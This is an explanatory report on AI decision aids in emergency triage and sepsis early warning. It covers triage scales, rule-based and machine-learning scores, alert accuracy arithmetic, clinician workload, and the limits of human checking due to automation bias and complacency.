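# AI decision support in emergency triage: workload, early warning and human checking

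## Emergency triage, early warning and the software that supports them

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments depend on it because patients often arrive faster than staff can see them. The United States had more than 143 million emergency visits in 2018, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). Early warning is the related task of watching patients already in care for early signs of deterioration, which means worsening that leads to events such as intensive care, cardiac arrest or death.

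Clinicians have long triaged patients and watched for deterioration using their own judgement and a few simple point scores. Hospitals and ambulance services now also use decision aids, software that gives a clinician a score, alert, summary or recommendation about a patient. A decision aid that scores patients repeatedly and signals a rising risk of deterioration is an early warning system. Supporters expect these systems to free clinicians' attention and give them time to act. Critics say the systems leave clinicians checking a machine's output, which they say people do badly, and that many warnings come late.

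### From the emergency call to the ward

Suppose a 70-year-old woman has had a cough and a fever for two days and is growing weaker. Her daughter calls 911. The dispatcher makes the first judgement of urgency without seeing the patient, then passes the daughter's account to an ambulance crew by radio and through a data terminal in the vehicle. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians about this work and describe several points at which information is lost or missed. Radio channels become congested, and a crew member busy with a procedure may not notice the patient's vital signs getting worse.

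At the house the crew reassess how urgent her case is, now that they can see her and measure her pulse and blood pressure. They hand her over at the hospital with spoken and electronic reports. If the ambulance service and the hospital use incompatible record systems, the receiving nurse may learn the woman's latest blood pressure but not that it has fallen since the crew first measured it.

The triage nurse then assesses the woman. According to Brann, Sterling and colleagues (2024), in *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing*, this usually involves a brief interview, a set of vital signs, a pain score, an urgency category and a note of one to three sentences, all in under ten minutes. The note often holds details that no tick-box captures, yet it may go unused for hours until a doctor makes a full assessment. If the woman gets worse in the waiting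 room, her category changes only when somebody looks at her again.

Suppose the doctor admits her. On the ward, nurses measure her vital signs at intervals, and she can deteriorate between two rounds. The Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017) sets the minimum frequency of observations for British hospitals: every 12 hours for patients whose signs are all normal, every four to six hours for those with slightly abnormal signs, and every hour for those with clearly abnormal ones. A patient with normal signs at ten in the evening may therefore wait until the next morning for her next check.

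### Acuity levels, undertriage and overtriage

The urgency category that the nurse assigns is the acuity level. On the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which the Emergency Nurses Association reports in use at 94% of American emergency departments, it runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The nurse works through four questions in order:

- Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing? If so, she is level 1.
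- Is she at high risk of deteriorating, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, she is usually level 2.
- How many different kinds of resource will she need? None makes her level 5, one makes her level 4, and two or more make her level 3. Any number of blood tests counts as one resource, and an X-ray as another.
- Are her vital signs in the danger zone? For adults the limits are a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92%. A patient beyond any of them calls for a second look and perhaps a more urgent level.

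Suppose the woman with the cough is alert, with a pulse of 104, 22 breaths a minute, a temperature of 38.3 °C, a systolic blood pressure (the upper figure) of 108 and an oxygen saturation of 95% without extra oxygen. The nurse sees no need for a lifesaving intervention and no obvious high risk. She expects blood tests, an X-ray and intravenous drugs, which points to level 3. Because of the pulse and breathing rate, she must then consider level 2, but the decision is hers. Much of the scale depends on such judgements, and nurses often get them wrong. The Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which they assigned the correct level 59% of the time, and one in which their accuracy on the high-risk question was about 43%.

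Undertriage means rating a patient as less urgent than she is, and overtriage means rating her as more urgent. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, measured both across 5.3 million adult visits to 21 hospitals in Northern California. Their cases of undertriage included level 3 patients who had septic shock, a collapse of the circulation due to infection, and later needed a breathing tube and drugs to hold up their blood pressure. They counted a level 3 patient who went home without any test, scan or injection as overtriaged. By the study's definitions, nurses undertriaged 3.3% of visits and overtriaged 28.9%. Nurses had put 65.9% of the patients who turned out to need critical treatment at level 1 or 2.

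Sax and colleagues judged triage decisions by the care each patient later received, which the nurse could not have known. This matters most for the overtriage figure, because a nurse may have had good reason to worry about a patient who then needed nothing, and the number of tests depends partly on the doctor. The same paper cites research in which emergency physicians differed twofold in how much they ordered. The undertriage figure is more reliable, since few patients receive a breathing tube without needing one, although some intubated patients will have deteriorated only after triage.

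### Scores that follow fixed rules

The first tools for catching such patients were short checklists of vital signs. Many dealt with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, because sepsis is common, often fatal and hard to recognise early.

A 1992 conference defined sepsis as an infection plus at least two signs of systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS). The meta-analysis *Head-to-head comparison of qSOFA and SIRS criteria* lists the four signs: a temperature above 38 °C or below 36 °C, a heart rate above 90, more than 20 breaths a minute, and a white blood cell count above 12,000 or below 4,000 per microlitre. The clinician sees the number of signs present, from 0 to 4. The white blood cell count needs a blood sample, which staff at the four hospitals in Brann and colleagues' study typically took about 45 minutes after the patient arrived.

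In 2016 an international task force replaced that definition and introduced the quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (qSOFA), a quicker bedside check that needs no laboratory tests. *The Central Role of the Inflammatory Response* lists the three qSOFA criteria, each worth one point: an altered mental state, a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, and a breathing rate of at least 22.

The National Early Warning Score is used to detect deterioration from any cause. The Royal College of Physicians published the current version, NEWS2, in *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). It uses six measurements: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, temperature, and level of consciousness, including new confusion. Each adds up to 3 points, depending on how far it is from normal, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more. A total of 5 or more triggers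 an urgent review by a clinician trained in acute illness, and 7 or more triggers an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills. A single measurement that scores 3 also triggers an urgent review, even if the total is below 5. Staff see the result on a colour-coded chart or as a number in the electronic record, sometimes with an automatic alert. The College tells them to treat the score as an aid and to escalate care whenever they are worried, even if the score is low.

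The three scores can give different results for the same patient. The woman with the cough meets three SIRS criteria before anyone has drawn blood. She scores one out of three on qSOFA, for her breathing rate. On NEWS2 she gets two points for breathing rate and one each for oxygen, blood pressure, pulse and temperature, for a total of 6, which is enough for an urgent review.

Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the international guideline on sepsis, cite a comparison across 221,429 ambulance records in which NEWS2 identified 73.1% of the patients with sepsis and qSOFA identified 23.1%. For hospitals, they strongly recommend SIRS, NEWS, NEWS2 or the older Modified Early Warning Score over qSOFA as a single screening tool. They make no recommendation on using artificial intelligence for screening and leave the question to future comparative studies.

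### Models that learn from records and models that read notes

Experts choose the signs and points in a rule-based score, whereas a program works out the weights in a machine-learning risk score from past patients whose outcomes are on record. A machine-learning score can use far more information than a nurse could add up and account for combinations, such as a mildly raised pulse that matters only alongside certain words in the note.

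Brann and colleagues, from Vital Software and Emory University, built a sepsis model from more than a million adult visits to four American emergency departments. It takes in age, sex, vital signs and the text of the triage note. A small language model converts the note into numbers, and a second program, which combines many decision trees, estimates the likelihood of sepsis from those numbers and the other data. The team set the cut-off for flagging a patient with the aim of flagging no more than 15% of patients without sepsis. A companion model updates the estimate each hour as laboratory results come in. The team tested the models on old records, so no clinician saw the output. In a working system, the clinician would typically see a risk figure, a colour or an alert. Brann and colleagues also produced heat maps that mark which words in the note raised or lowered the estimate.

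Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are trained on vast amounts of general text and can read a note without any training on the hospital's own patients. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, tested several of them on the records of 39,375 patients at a Greek university hospital. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, the researchers gave the models each patient's age, symptoms, vital signs and level of consciousness, and asked for an ESI level, a referral and a decision on admission. Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, gave GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI, the narrower task of reading two children's notes and picking the more urgent case. Across 228,104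 visits it was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it did better when the two children differed more in acuity.

A language model can give a clinician its answer in sentences, such as a suggested triage level with reasons or a summary of a long record. These are easier to read than a bare risk figure but take longer to check, since the clinician may need to compare each stated fact with the chart.

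### When the output reaches the clinician

Even with the same model, a nurse's task can differ considerably depending on when the output appears. The software may suggest an acuity level before she has formed a view, so she starts from that suggestion and decides whether to depart from it. Alternatively, it may show its level only after she has entered her own, so she compares the two. Some aids interrupt the clinician with a pop-up window or phone message, whether or not anyone has judged the patient yet, while others stay in the record until somebody opens them.

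In 2024, Born, Schwarz and colleagues reviewed 83 studies in *The role of information systems in emergency department decision-making*. They separated automatic alerts from tools that clinicians have to look up, and information that arrives before a working diagnosis from information that arrives after it. Before the diagnosis, 6 of 18 studies of automatic alerts reported an improvement, compared with 8 of 9 studies of look-up tools. After the diagnosis, 16 of 17 studies of automatic alerts about unnecessary scans found a benefit, as did all 11 studies of automatic alerts about the choice or dose of a drug. Born and colleagues suggest that doctors have too much to take in during the first minutes to respond to alerts, and become more receptive once they have a working diagnosis.

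That is plausible, but the counts are not directly comparable. Many of the early alerts had to reduce deaths or shorten hospital stays to count as a success, while the later ones mostly had to change a single order. Also, clinicians who open a look-up tool have already decided they want help.

### How to read the accuracy figures

Sensitivity is the share of truly ill patients that a system flags. Specificity is the share of the other patients that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are truly ill. It comes closest to what a nurse experiences on a shift, which is how often an alert is right.

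A system can do well on the first two measures and still produce mostly false alerts. For example, a hypothetical department might have 10,000 visits, 2% of them involving a critically ill patient, and use a system with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Critically ill | Not critically ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| No alert | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

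Of 1,140 alerts, 160 are correct, a positive predictive value of 14%. False alerts outnumber true ones because the 10% error rate applies to the 9,800 people who are not critically ill, while the 80% success rate applies to only the 200 who are. If 10% of visits involved critical illness, the same system would give 800 true alerts and 900 false ones, raising its positive predictive value to 47%. The rarity of critical illness also makes the "no alert" row look better. More than 99% of the patients in that row are not critically ill, but a system that never gave an alert would be right about 98% of all patients.

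The same arithmetic applies to real systems. Brann and colleagues' triage model had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 85%, and 18% of its flags were correct. In the ambulance data that Prescott and colleagues cite, NEWS2 had a specificity of 81.6% and a positive predictive value of 6.5%, or about one true case in every 15 positive screens.

Researchers often report a different figure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a model scores a random ill patient above a random well one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Narang and colleagues' test with pairs of children uses much the same idea. AUROC describes how well a model ranks patients across all possible cut-offs, but a hospital has to pick one cut-off and handle the alerts it produces. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) pooled four studies of AI triage in adults and found an AUROC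 of 0.874, which is high. They caution that such a figure does not establish better performance at the cut-offs clinicians would use, or better outcomes for patients.

Lead time also matters for early warning systems. It is the time between an alert and a stated later event, such as the onset of illness or the first treatment order. Brann and colleagues counted back from the first order for intravenous antibiotics, and included patients who had no such order within 12 hours. Their models had flagged 36% of the patients with sepsis three hours before the order, 50% two hours before and 68% one hour before. However, a doctor may suspect sepsis well before ordering the drug.

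### Workload, bias and complacency

None of these figures describes the person who receives the alert. Hou and colleagues cite earlier research in which people monitoring an automated system noticed its failures more slowly than people doing the task themselves. People debating decision aids use a handful of terms for effects of this kind.

Cognitive workload is the mental effort a task requires. For a triage nurse, it includes the effort of questioning one patient while keeping in mind who else is waiting.

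Cognitive offload means handing part of the mental effort of a task to a tool. A nurse does this when she lets the record system add up a NEWS2 score instead of working it out herself.

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire in which people rate the workload of a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. It measures how demanding the work felt, which can differ from how quickly or how well they did it.

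Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A nurse shows it if she accepts the software's mistaken level 4 for the woman with the cough, or if she overlooks the woman's new confusion on the ward because no alert has appeared.

Automation complacency means checking a machine less than its error rate warrants, usually because it has been reliable. A nurse who has seen a hundred correct suggestions and no longer looks at the vital signs they are based on is complacent, even if the next suggestion is also correct.

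## The case for giving clinicians software that sorts and watches

The case for decision aids starts with how little attention emergency clinicians have to spare. Supporters argue in five steps:

1. Emergency clinicians work near the limit of their attention.
2. Overload changes how they think about a patient.
3. Software can watch every patient at once.
4. It can pick up a pattern of illness before anyone suspects it.
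5. Earlier notice allows earlier treatment, which helps the patient.

The points about overload support using software to reduce clinicians' mental effort, and the points about patterns and treatment support using it to warn them early. A tool can do one without the other. A program that summarises a long record may save a doctor effort without warning her of anything, while an alarm may warn her in good time but add to her work.

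### Little attention to spare

Emergency physicians face an average of 9.7 interruptions an hour and primary care physicians 3.9, according to figures in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning*. *Cognitive Burden in Emergency Care* cites research on 305 emergency nurses, 90% of whom had a moderately high mental workload. The British triage nurses interviewed for *Assessments Under Pressure* described cutting their assessments short under pressure and weighing the department's capacity as much as the patient's condition.

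Clinicians believe that overload harms their work. In *Emergency Clinicians' Perceived Consequences of High Cognitive Load on Patient Care* (2026), 92 clinicians rated the effect of overload on a scale from -100 (much worse) to 100 (much better). The average was -29.5 for diagnosis and -26.1 for treatment. Those with 11 or more years of practice reported harm to diagnosis in a larger share of their shifts, although the researchers had expected experienced clinicians to report fewer problems.

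These are opinions, and there is less direct evidence of mistakes. *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work* reviews studies in which interruptions were associated with higher workload, poorer awareness of the situation and delays, but only one study linked them to more errors. The three experiments in *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* did not show that interruptions harmed diagnosis.

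### What high load does to physicians' decisions

In *Thinking versus Doing*, Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect of overload in ordinary care, using 76,001 adult visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, between July 2017 and June 2019. About three-quarters of the 610 clinicians were residents, doctors still in specialist training.

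Handel and colleagues compared each clinician with herself at busier and quieter moments, because some doctors take on more patients than others and also practise differently, which would make a comparison between doctors misleading. Physicians at this hospital usually take the next patient from a board that shows little more than the main complaint, acuity level and waiting time. Which doctor a patient gets, and how busy that doctor is, therefore depends largely on who happens to arrive when, which the researchers call quasi-random. They also adjusted for complaint, acuity level, hour, weekday and stage of the shift.

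The researchers used the hospital's audit log, which time-stamps every click in the electronic record, to see what each physician ordered and when. The log does not measure mental effort, so they estimated it from the physician's other patients. A statistical model predicted how demanding each patient would be, using only information available before a doctor took the case. The researchers calculated a physician's load at any moment by adding the predictions for every other patient she had dealt with in the previous 90 minutes.

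The researchers also measured how far a physician had narrowed down the diagnosis before ordering tests. They used entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits: H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible diagnosis. Four equally likely diagnoses carry 2 bits of uncertainty and two carry 1 bit, so narrowing four to two removes 1 bit. For each complaint, they calculated the uncertainty about the diagnosis, then subtracted the uncertainty that remained given the tests the physician chose first. The difference measures how well the physician targeted those tests.

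| Outcome | One standard deviation more load | Highest fifth of load compared with lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests in each batch of orders | +4% | +9% |
| The 25 most common tests | about +7% | about +18% |
| Less common tests | −5% | about −17% |
| Information gain shown by the first tests | −2% | −5% |
| Time spent editing a note | −7% | −23% |
| Admission to hospital | +9% | +28% (highest tenth compared with lowest) |

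Handel and colleagues conclude that overloaded physicians replace thinking with testing. These physicians order the standard tests for a complaint and fewer tests chosen for the particular patient. They also placed more batches of orders per visit, which is hard to reconcile with the alternative explanation that busy doctors order everything at once to save a second trip. Medication orders, which take less deliberation, did not change with load.

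The rise in admissions is the costliest effect. An increase in load of one standard deviation raised the chance of admission from about 24% to 26%. The extra patients admitted were healthier than the usual admissions. They were about half as likely to be at acuity level 2 and had about half as many abnormal vital signs. Handel and colleagues suggest that physicians who are less sure of the diagnosis admit patients to be safe.

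The testing results are the most reliable because the researchers measured workload at the moment of each order. For admissions, they used the physician's busiest moment during the visit, which may inflate the figure because longer visits give more chances for a busy moment. The loss of precision is real but tiny, about 0.01 bits, equivalent to a 0.7% increase in the number of plausible diagnoses. The study had too few deaths to show whether overload increased mortality, and readmissions within 30 days did not change. The study covered one academic hospital and did not measure triage nurses' decisions.

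The study by Handel and colleagues is good evidence that load changes what physicians do, but weak evidence that it harms patients. They simulated a scheduling rule that sends each new patient to the physician with the lowest load, and did not test a decision aid. With everything else held fixed, the rule cut tests from 4.55 to 3.76 per visit and admissions from 23.8% to 22.2%. A hospital that accepts these findings could therefore improve its scheduling or add staff, and leave clinical judgement to the clinicians.

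### Watching every patient at once

Scheduling cannot help patients while nobody is looking at them. A nurse can examine only one person at a time, and ward patients may go hours between checks. In UC San Diego's *Study: AI Surveillance Tool Successfully Helps to Predict Sepsis, Saves Lives*, Gabriel Wardi, an emergency physician who helped study the sepsis model COMPOSER, describes it as "continuously surveilling every patient for signs of possible sepsis". COMPOSER starts monitoring when a patient checks in, so it covers the waiting room, where an acuity level can quickly go out of date.

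Software can recalculate a score for hundreds of patients every hour, but each score depends on what staff and devices enter in the record. If nobody has measured a patient's blood pressure since ten in the evening, the score at four in the morning uses a six-hour-old reading.

### Saria: screening before suspicion

Suchi Saria, the founder and chief executive of Bayesian Health, which sells sepsis-warning software, argues that a blood test for sepsis cannot give warning before a doctor suspects the illness, because doctors order the test only once they suspect it. According to Bayesian Health (2026), the same limit applies to the other sepsis products cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medical devices, because they are either blood tests or risk scores calculated from blood tests. Software that scores every patient without waiting for a request can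 flag those who "don't yet look sick". Saria says this creates lead time and lets clinicians "get ahead of deterioration instead of reacting to it".

Screening everyone makes false alerts much harder to avoid. Bayesian Health puts the share of patients with sepsis at 2 to 4% in acute care overall, and at 20 to 40% among those whose doctors already suspect it. The hypothetical system from the earlier example would be right in 77% of its alerts if 30% of patients had sepsis, but in only 20% if 3% did. Saria's approach therefore needs a far more precise model than a test ordered on suspicion does. The company says its model is precise enough, and that clinicians ignore other continuous monitors because those monitors alert constantly.

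Saria is right that a test clinicians order only once they suspect a condition can't be what first alerts them to it, but a continuous monitor may also alert them too late. The model may respond to a fever and racing pulse that the nurse has already noticed, or to a blood test that the doctor ordered because she was worried. In either case the alert tells them nothing new, even if it precedes the formal diagnosis by hours.

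### Rossetti: a warning already in the record

By contrast, Sarah Rossetti, a nurse and informatics researcher at Columbia University, argues that somebody on a hospital ward often does suspect trouble early, but the rest of the team does not find out. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, give examples of what nurses notice. A patient turns pale as she needs a little more oxygen, her blood pressure recovers more slowly after a nurse turns her in bed, or her mental state shifts slightly. They call vital signs and laboratory results "late and noisy" by comparison.

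A worried nurse takes measurements more often than the rules require and at unusual times, adds comments to the readings, or withholds a scheduled drug, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021). These actions leave traces in the electronic record, but colleagues rarely look at them. Physicians move between several units and have little time to read nurses' notes, according to *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021). On paper, a nurse could circle a value in red or clip a coloured sheet to the front of the chart, but electronic records have no equally visible signal.

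Suppose the woman with the cough is now on the ward, and her nurse keeps turning up the oxygen to hold her saturation at 95%. Her saturation looks stable, and her NEWS2 score goes up when she starts on oxygen but not as the dose rises. The nurse's repeated checks and comments are the evidence that she is getting worse, and Rossetti's early warning system, CONCERN, scores patients from patterns of this kind. David Albers, who helped to develop it, says in Casey (2025), *How AI Uses Nurses' Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals*, that a white blood cell count at 2 a.m. is a strong signal simply because somebody wanted one at that hour.

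Rossetti and Saria therefore mean different things by an early warning. Saria wants software to find patients nobody is worried about. Rossetti and colleagues write that with CONCERN, "the nurse is already aware that the patient is at risk". The time gained comes from the doctor learning sooner what the nurse knows. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti describes the purpose as "making nurses' expert instincts visible to the entire care team".

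Separate research supports the premise that nurses notice early when a patient is deteriorating. In *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), nurses on four hospital units rated their worry about each patient on a five-point scale at the start of every shift. Across 3,185 patients, worry predicted deterioration within 24 hours. CONCERN, by contrast, has to infer nurses' worry from their record-keeping. Rossetti and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult because nurses sometimes enter a batch of readings hours late, hospitals have different charting rules, and an anxious beginner may check a patient as often as a worried expert.

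A busy shift might also weaken the signal, since a nurse with too many patients has less time for extra checks. Rossetti (2026), in *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI*, offers some reassurance. When hospitals relaxed their documentation rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, nurses with high workloads cut routine entries, such as confirming that a patient wore a wristband, but kept recording the clinical information that guides care.

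### From earlier notice to earlier treatment

Supporters most often use sepsis to show why hours matter. Bayesian Health cites a fall in survival of up to 7.6% for each hour treatment is delayed. That figure does not measure how much a patient gains if treatment begins before she has clear signs of illness.

Rossetti studied 54 patients in the CONCERN trial whose warning score had risen in the 48 hours before an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Each additional hour between the rise and the transfer was associated with 28% higher odds of death, and all the patients who died were transferred at least 36 hours after the rise. The sample is very small, and nobody assigned patients to early or late transfer. Doctors may have waited longer with patients whose illness was harder to recognise or treat.

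A warning also has to change what clinicians do. "If you can't change clinician action, then you're not going to drive outcomes," Saria told MedCity News for *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026). An earlier trial supports her point. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients hospitalized* (2013), patients who triggered alerts were about nine times as likely to die as those who didn't, but notifying a nurse changed neither deaths nor transfers to intensive care.

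### Where the argument could fail

Several links in the argument are claims about what happens in practice, and evidence could show them to be wrong:

- Software has to remove more effort than it adds. In San Francisco, the number of patients a physician was handling explained 86% of the variation in load, and a decision aid leaves that number as it is. If clinicians spend as long reading and checking the output as they save, there is no offload.
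- A triage aid has to recognise the sickest patients, including those whom nurses underrate. Agreeing with nurses about sprained ankles does little for safety.
- Alerts have to arrive before clinicians suspect trouble or, in Rossetti's version, before the doctor hears of the nurse's concern. Arriving before a late event such as a transfer to intensive care is not enough. Rossetti and colleagues found that a high CONCERN score was about as informative 48 hours before an event as a high NEWS score was 6 hours before, but that compares two scores and leaves out what the nurse already knew.
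- Clinicians have to respond with something useful that they would not otherwise have done, and the benefit has to outweigh the harm of treating patients who turn out not to be ill.
- Clinicians have to keep looking for themselves. If they relax because software is watching, a missed alert becomes more dangerous. CONCERN would suffer twice, because nurses who check less also give it less to work with.

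## The case that checking a machine's output is a weak safeguard

The usual safeguard against a decision aid's mistakes is a clinician who reviews its output and can overrule it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, report that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend such a review. But they object that it rests on a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can look after patients and reliably catch a complex system's errors at the same time. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, also consider human vigilance an unreliable safeguard.

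The main argument is that a human check tends to lose value as the software improves. Engineers encountered this problem decades ago in process plants and cockpits.

### What automation leaves for people to do

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic case in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers who regard human operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators the tasks that the designers don't know how to automate. The operators must then watch the system and take over when it fails.

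People are poor at monitoring machines. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when little was happening on it. Engineers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators stop paying close attention to equipment that has long worked acceptably. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

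Taking over is also difficult because manual skills fade without use and people struggle to recall knowledge they rarely need. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that those who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators who have only been watching lack that picture when the alarm sounds, and they have to act when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than routine operation.

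Bainbridge also argued that if a computer weighs more information than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can verify its reasoning as it works. The person can only judge whether the answer looks acceptable. But the owners installed the computer because they thought human judgement was not good enough, so it is unclear whose answer to accept when the two differ. Bainbridge called checking the computer "an impossible task". A triage nurse has a similar problem when a model built from many decision trees suggests level 4. She cannot retrace the calculation, so she can only decide whether level 4 seems right, using the same judgement the software was supposed to improve.

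The comparison with a control room fits the waiting room and the ward better than the triage desk. At the desk, a nurse still questions and measures every patient, and Bainbridge herself observed that operators notice abnormal values in the readings they use for their own work. In the waiting room and on the ward, software may take the place of a person watching the patients. The loss of skill that concerned Bainbridge would also be slow to appear. She worried that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack their abilities. Today's senior nurses likewise learned triage without a model's suggestions.

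### How attention moves away from a reliable machine

Bainbridge described people who have little to do except watch, whereas emergency clinicians have too much to do. Agius, Cassar and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging digital technologies to enhance patient safety*, found overload and fatigue, among other hazards, in triage nurses in Malta.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experimental research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency arises when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Suppose a triage nurse has software that suggests an acuity level for each patient. She must also take a history, calm a relative, answer the telephone and watch the queue. The telephone keeps ringing if she ignores it, but usually nothing happens if she doesn't check a suggested level, because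 the level was right. Her attention goes to the tasks that more obviously need it. Each skipped check that does no harm makes the next one easier to skip, a process that Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, call "learned carelessness". She then accepts a wrong suggestion because it looks like all the others.

On this account, complacency has little to do with laziness or ignorance. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as novices, and report that simple practice does not overcome it. Paying less attention to a dependable tool is also partly sensible. Doing so becomes complacency only when the nurse checks less than the tool's error rate warrants, and she seldom knows that rate.

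High reliability makes the problem worse because it leaves a clinician few errors to learn from. Suppose she sees 50 patients a shift, one of them critically ill. If the software misses 10% of critical patients, she will meet such an error about once in ten shifts. If it misses 1%, she will meet one in a hundred shifts, or roughly once every five months of full-time work. She may not recognise even that one, because the patient has usually moved to another part of the hospital before the mistake shows. Steady performance also gives her no reminder to be careful, as noticeable bursts of errors would, say after each update.

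Some older findings complicate this case. Bainbridge cites a 1972 study in which operators left most decisions to the computer when they had little to do, and overrode it much more often when they were busy. Busy people may either distrust a machine or rely on it, depending on what they think it can do.

It is also uncertain how far the theory applies to hospitals. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found that few studies mentioned loss of skill or the difficulty of taking back control, and that researchers had not systematically tested either prospectively. Experiments that give clinicians deliberately wrong advice provide more direct evidence on automation bias.

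### Wrong advice and missing alerts

Automation bias produces errors of commission, in which the clinician follows wrong advice, such as a mistaken level 4 for the woman with the cough. It also produces errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because the machine gave no signal, as when nobody notices the woman's confusion on the ward.

Clinicians have a better chance of avoiding the first kind of error, because they can compare the suggested level with the patient in front of them. An omission gives them no output to check. In the hypothetical department described earlier, with 10,000 visits, the system gave no alert for 8,860 patients, of whom 40 were critically ill. Staff would have to reassess about 220 of the patients without alerts to find one who was critically ill, which would amount to doing the monitoring that the early warning system was meant to take over.

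Reviewing the system's output before acting on it therefore protects mainly against false alerts and bad suggestions. It does much less for patients the system doesn't flag, who have the most to lose from a missed deterioration.

### The work of checking

Checking every output adds to a clinician's mental workload. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, use the term verification burden for the mental effort of reviewing a machine's output, validating it and reconciling it with one's own judgement. They distinguish this from the effort that a badly designed screen causes. Better design can remove much of the latter, but some verification burden remains as long as a person has to supervise the machine.

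Bainbridge had already described an example, a study by the engineer Arye Ephrath in which people performed worse with a computer's help than without it, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work. But she also cites another of Ephrath's studies, in which people controlling a single process did better by hand, while in the more complex setting of a cockpit simulator they did better with an autopilot. Bainbridge took this to mean that such help is most useful when workload is high, which favours using decision aids in a crowded emergency department.

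The promise that software will free clinicians' attention often comes with the promise that clinicians will catch its mistakes, but checking uses some of the attention that was meant to be freed. *Understanding the AI Wave* (2025), a brief by Joshua Biro and Doug Salvador for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes this trade-off. Clinicians who trust the software too much save the most time and are the least likely to notice its errors, while those who trust it too little may spend so long reviewing every decision that they save no time. A hospital can settle somewhere between these extremes, but it cannot save the most time possible and still have clinicians check every decision thoroughly.

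Disagreeing with the software takes more effort than accepting it, so a tired clinician has good reason to accept its output even when she doubts it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues imagine a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst after an AI tool has flagged it as probable cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the software turns out to be right.

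It remains unclear how heavy the burden of checking is in practice. Gong and colleagues reviewed 21 studies covering 2,885 health professionals, and none measured verification burden, automation bias or complacency with a validated instrument.

### What a second pair of eyes is worth

An invented example shows how much depends on whether the nurse thinks for herself. Suppose that nurses working alone miss 20% of critically ill patients, and that the software misses 10%. Either of them may escalate a patient, so a patient slips through only if both miss her:

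share missed by both = share the software misses × share of those patients whom the nurse also misses

Suppose the software misses 10% of patients and the nurse, judging for herself, misses 20%. If their misses are independent, she misses 20% of the patients the software missed, so together they miss 10% × 20% = 2%. If she copies the software, they miss 10%. If she copies it half the time and judges for herself the other half, they miss 6%.

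The nurse's and the model's errors may not be independent even if neither copies the other, because the model uses the nurse's triage note and vital-sign measurements. If a patient plays down her chest pain and the nurse leaves it out of the note, both will probably underrate her. The true figure is therefore likely to be above 2%, even with conscientious nurses.

Better software can lead to worse results if nurses stop checking it. Suppose the software misses 10% of critical patients and the nurses, judging independently, miss 20% of those, so both miss 2%. If an upgrade halves the software's misses to 5% but the nurses come to trust it completely, both will miss 5%. An upgrade that cut the software's misses to 1% would still leave patients better off, even if the nurses stopped checking.

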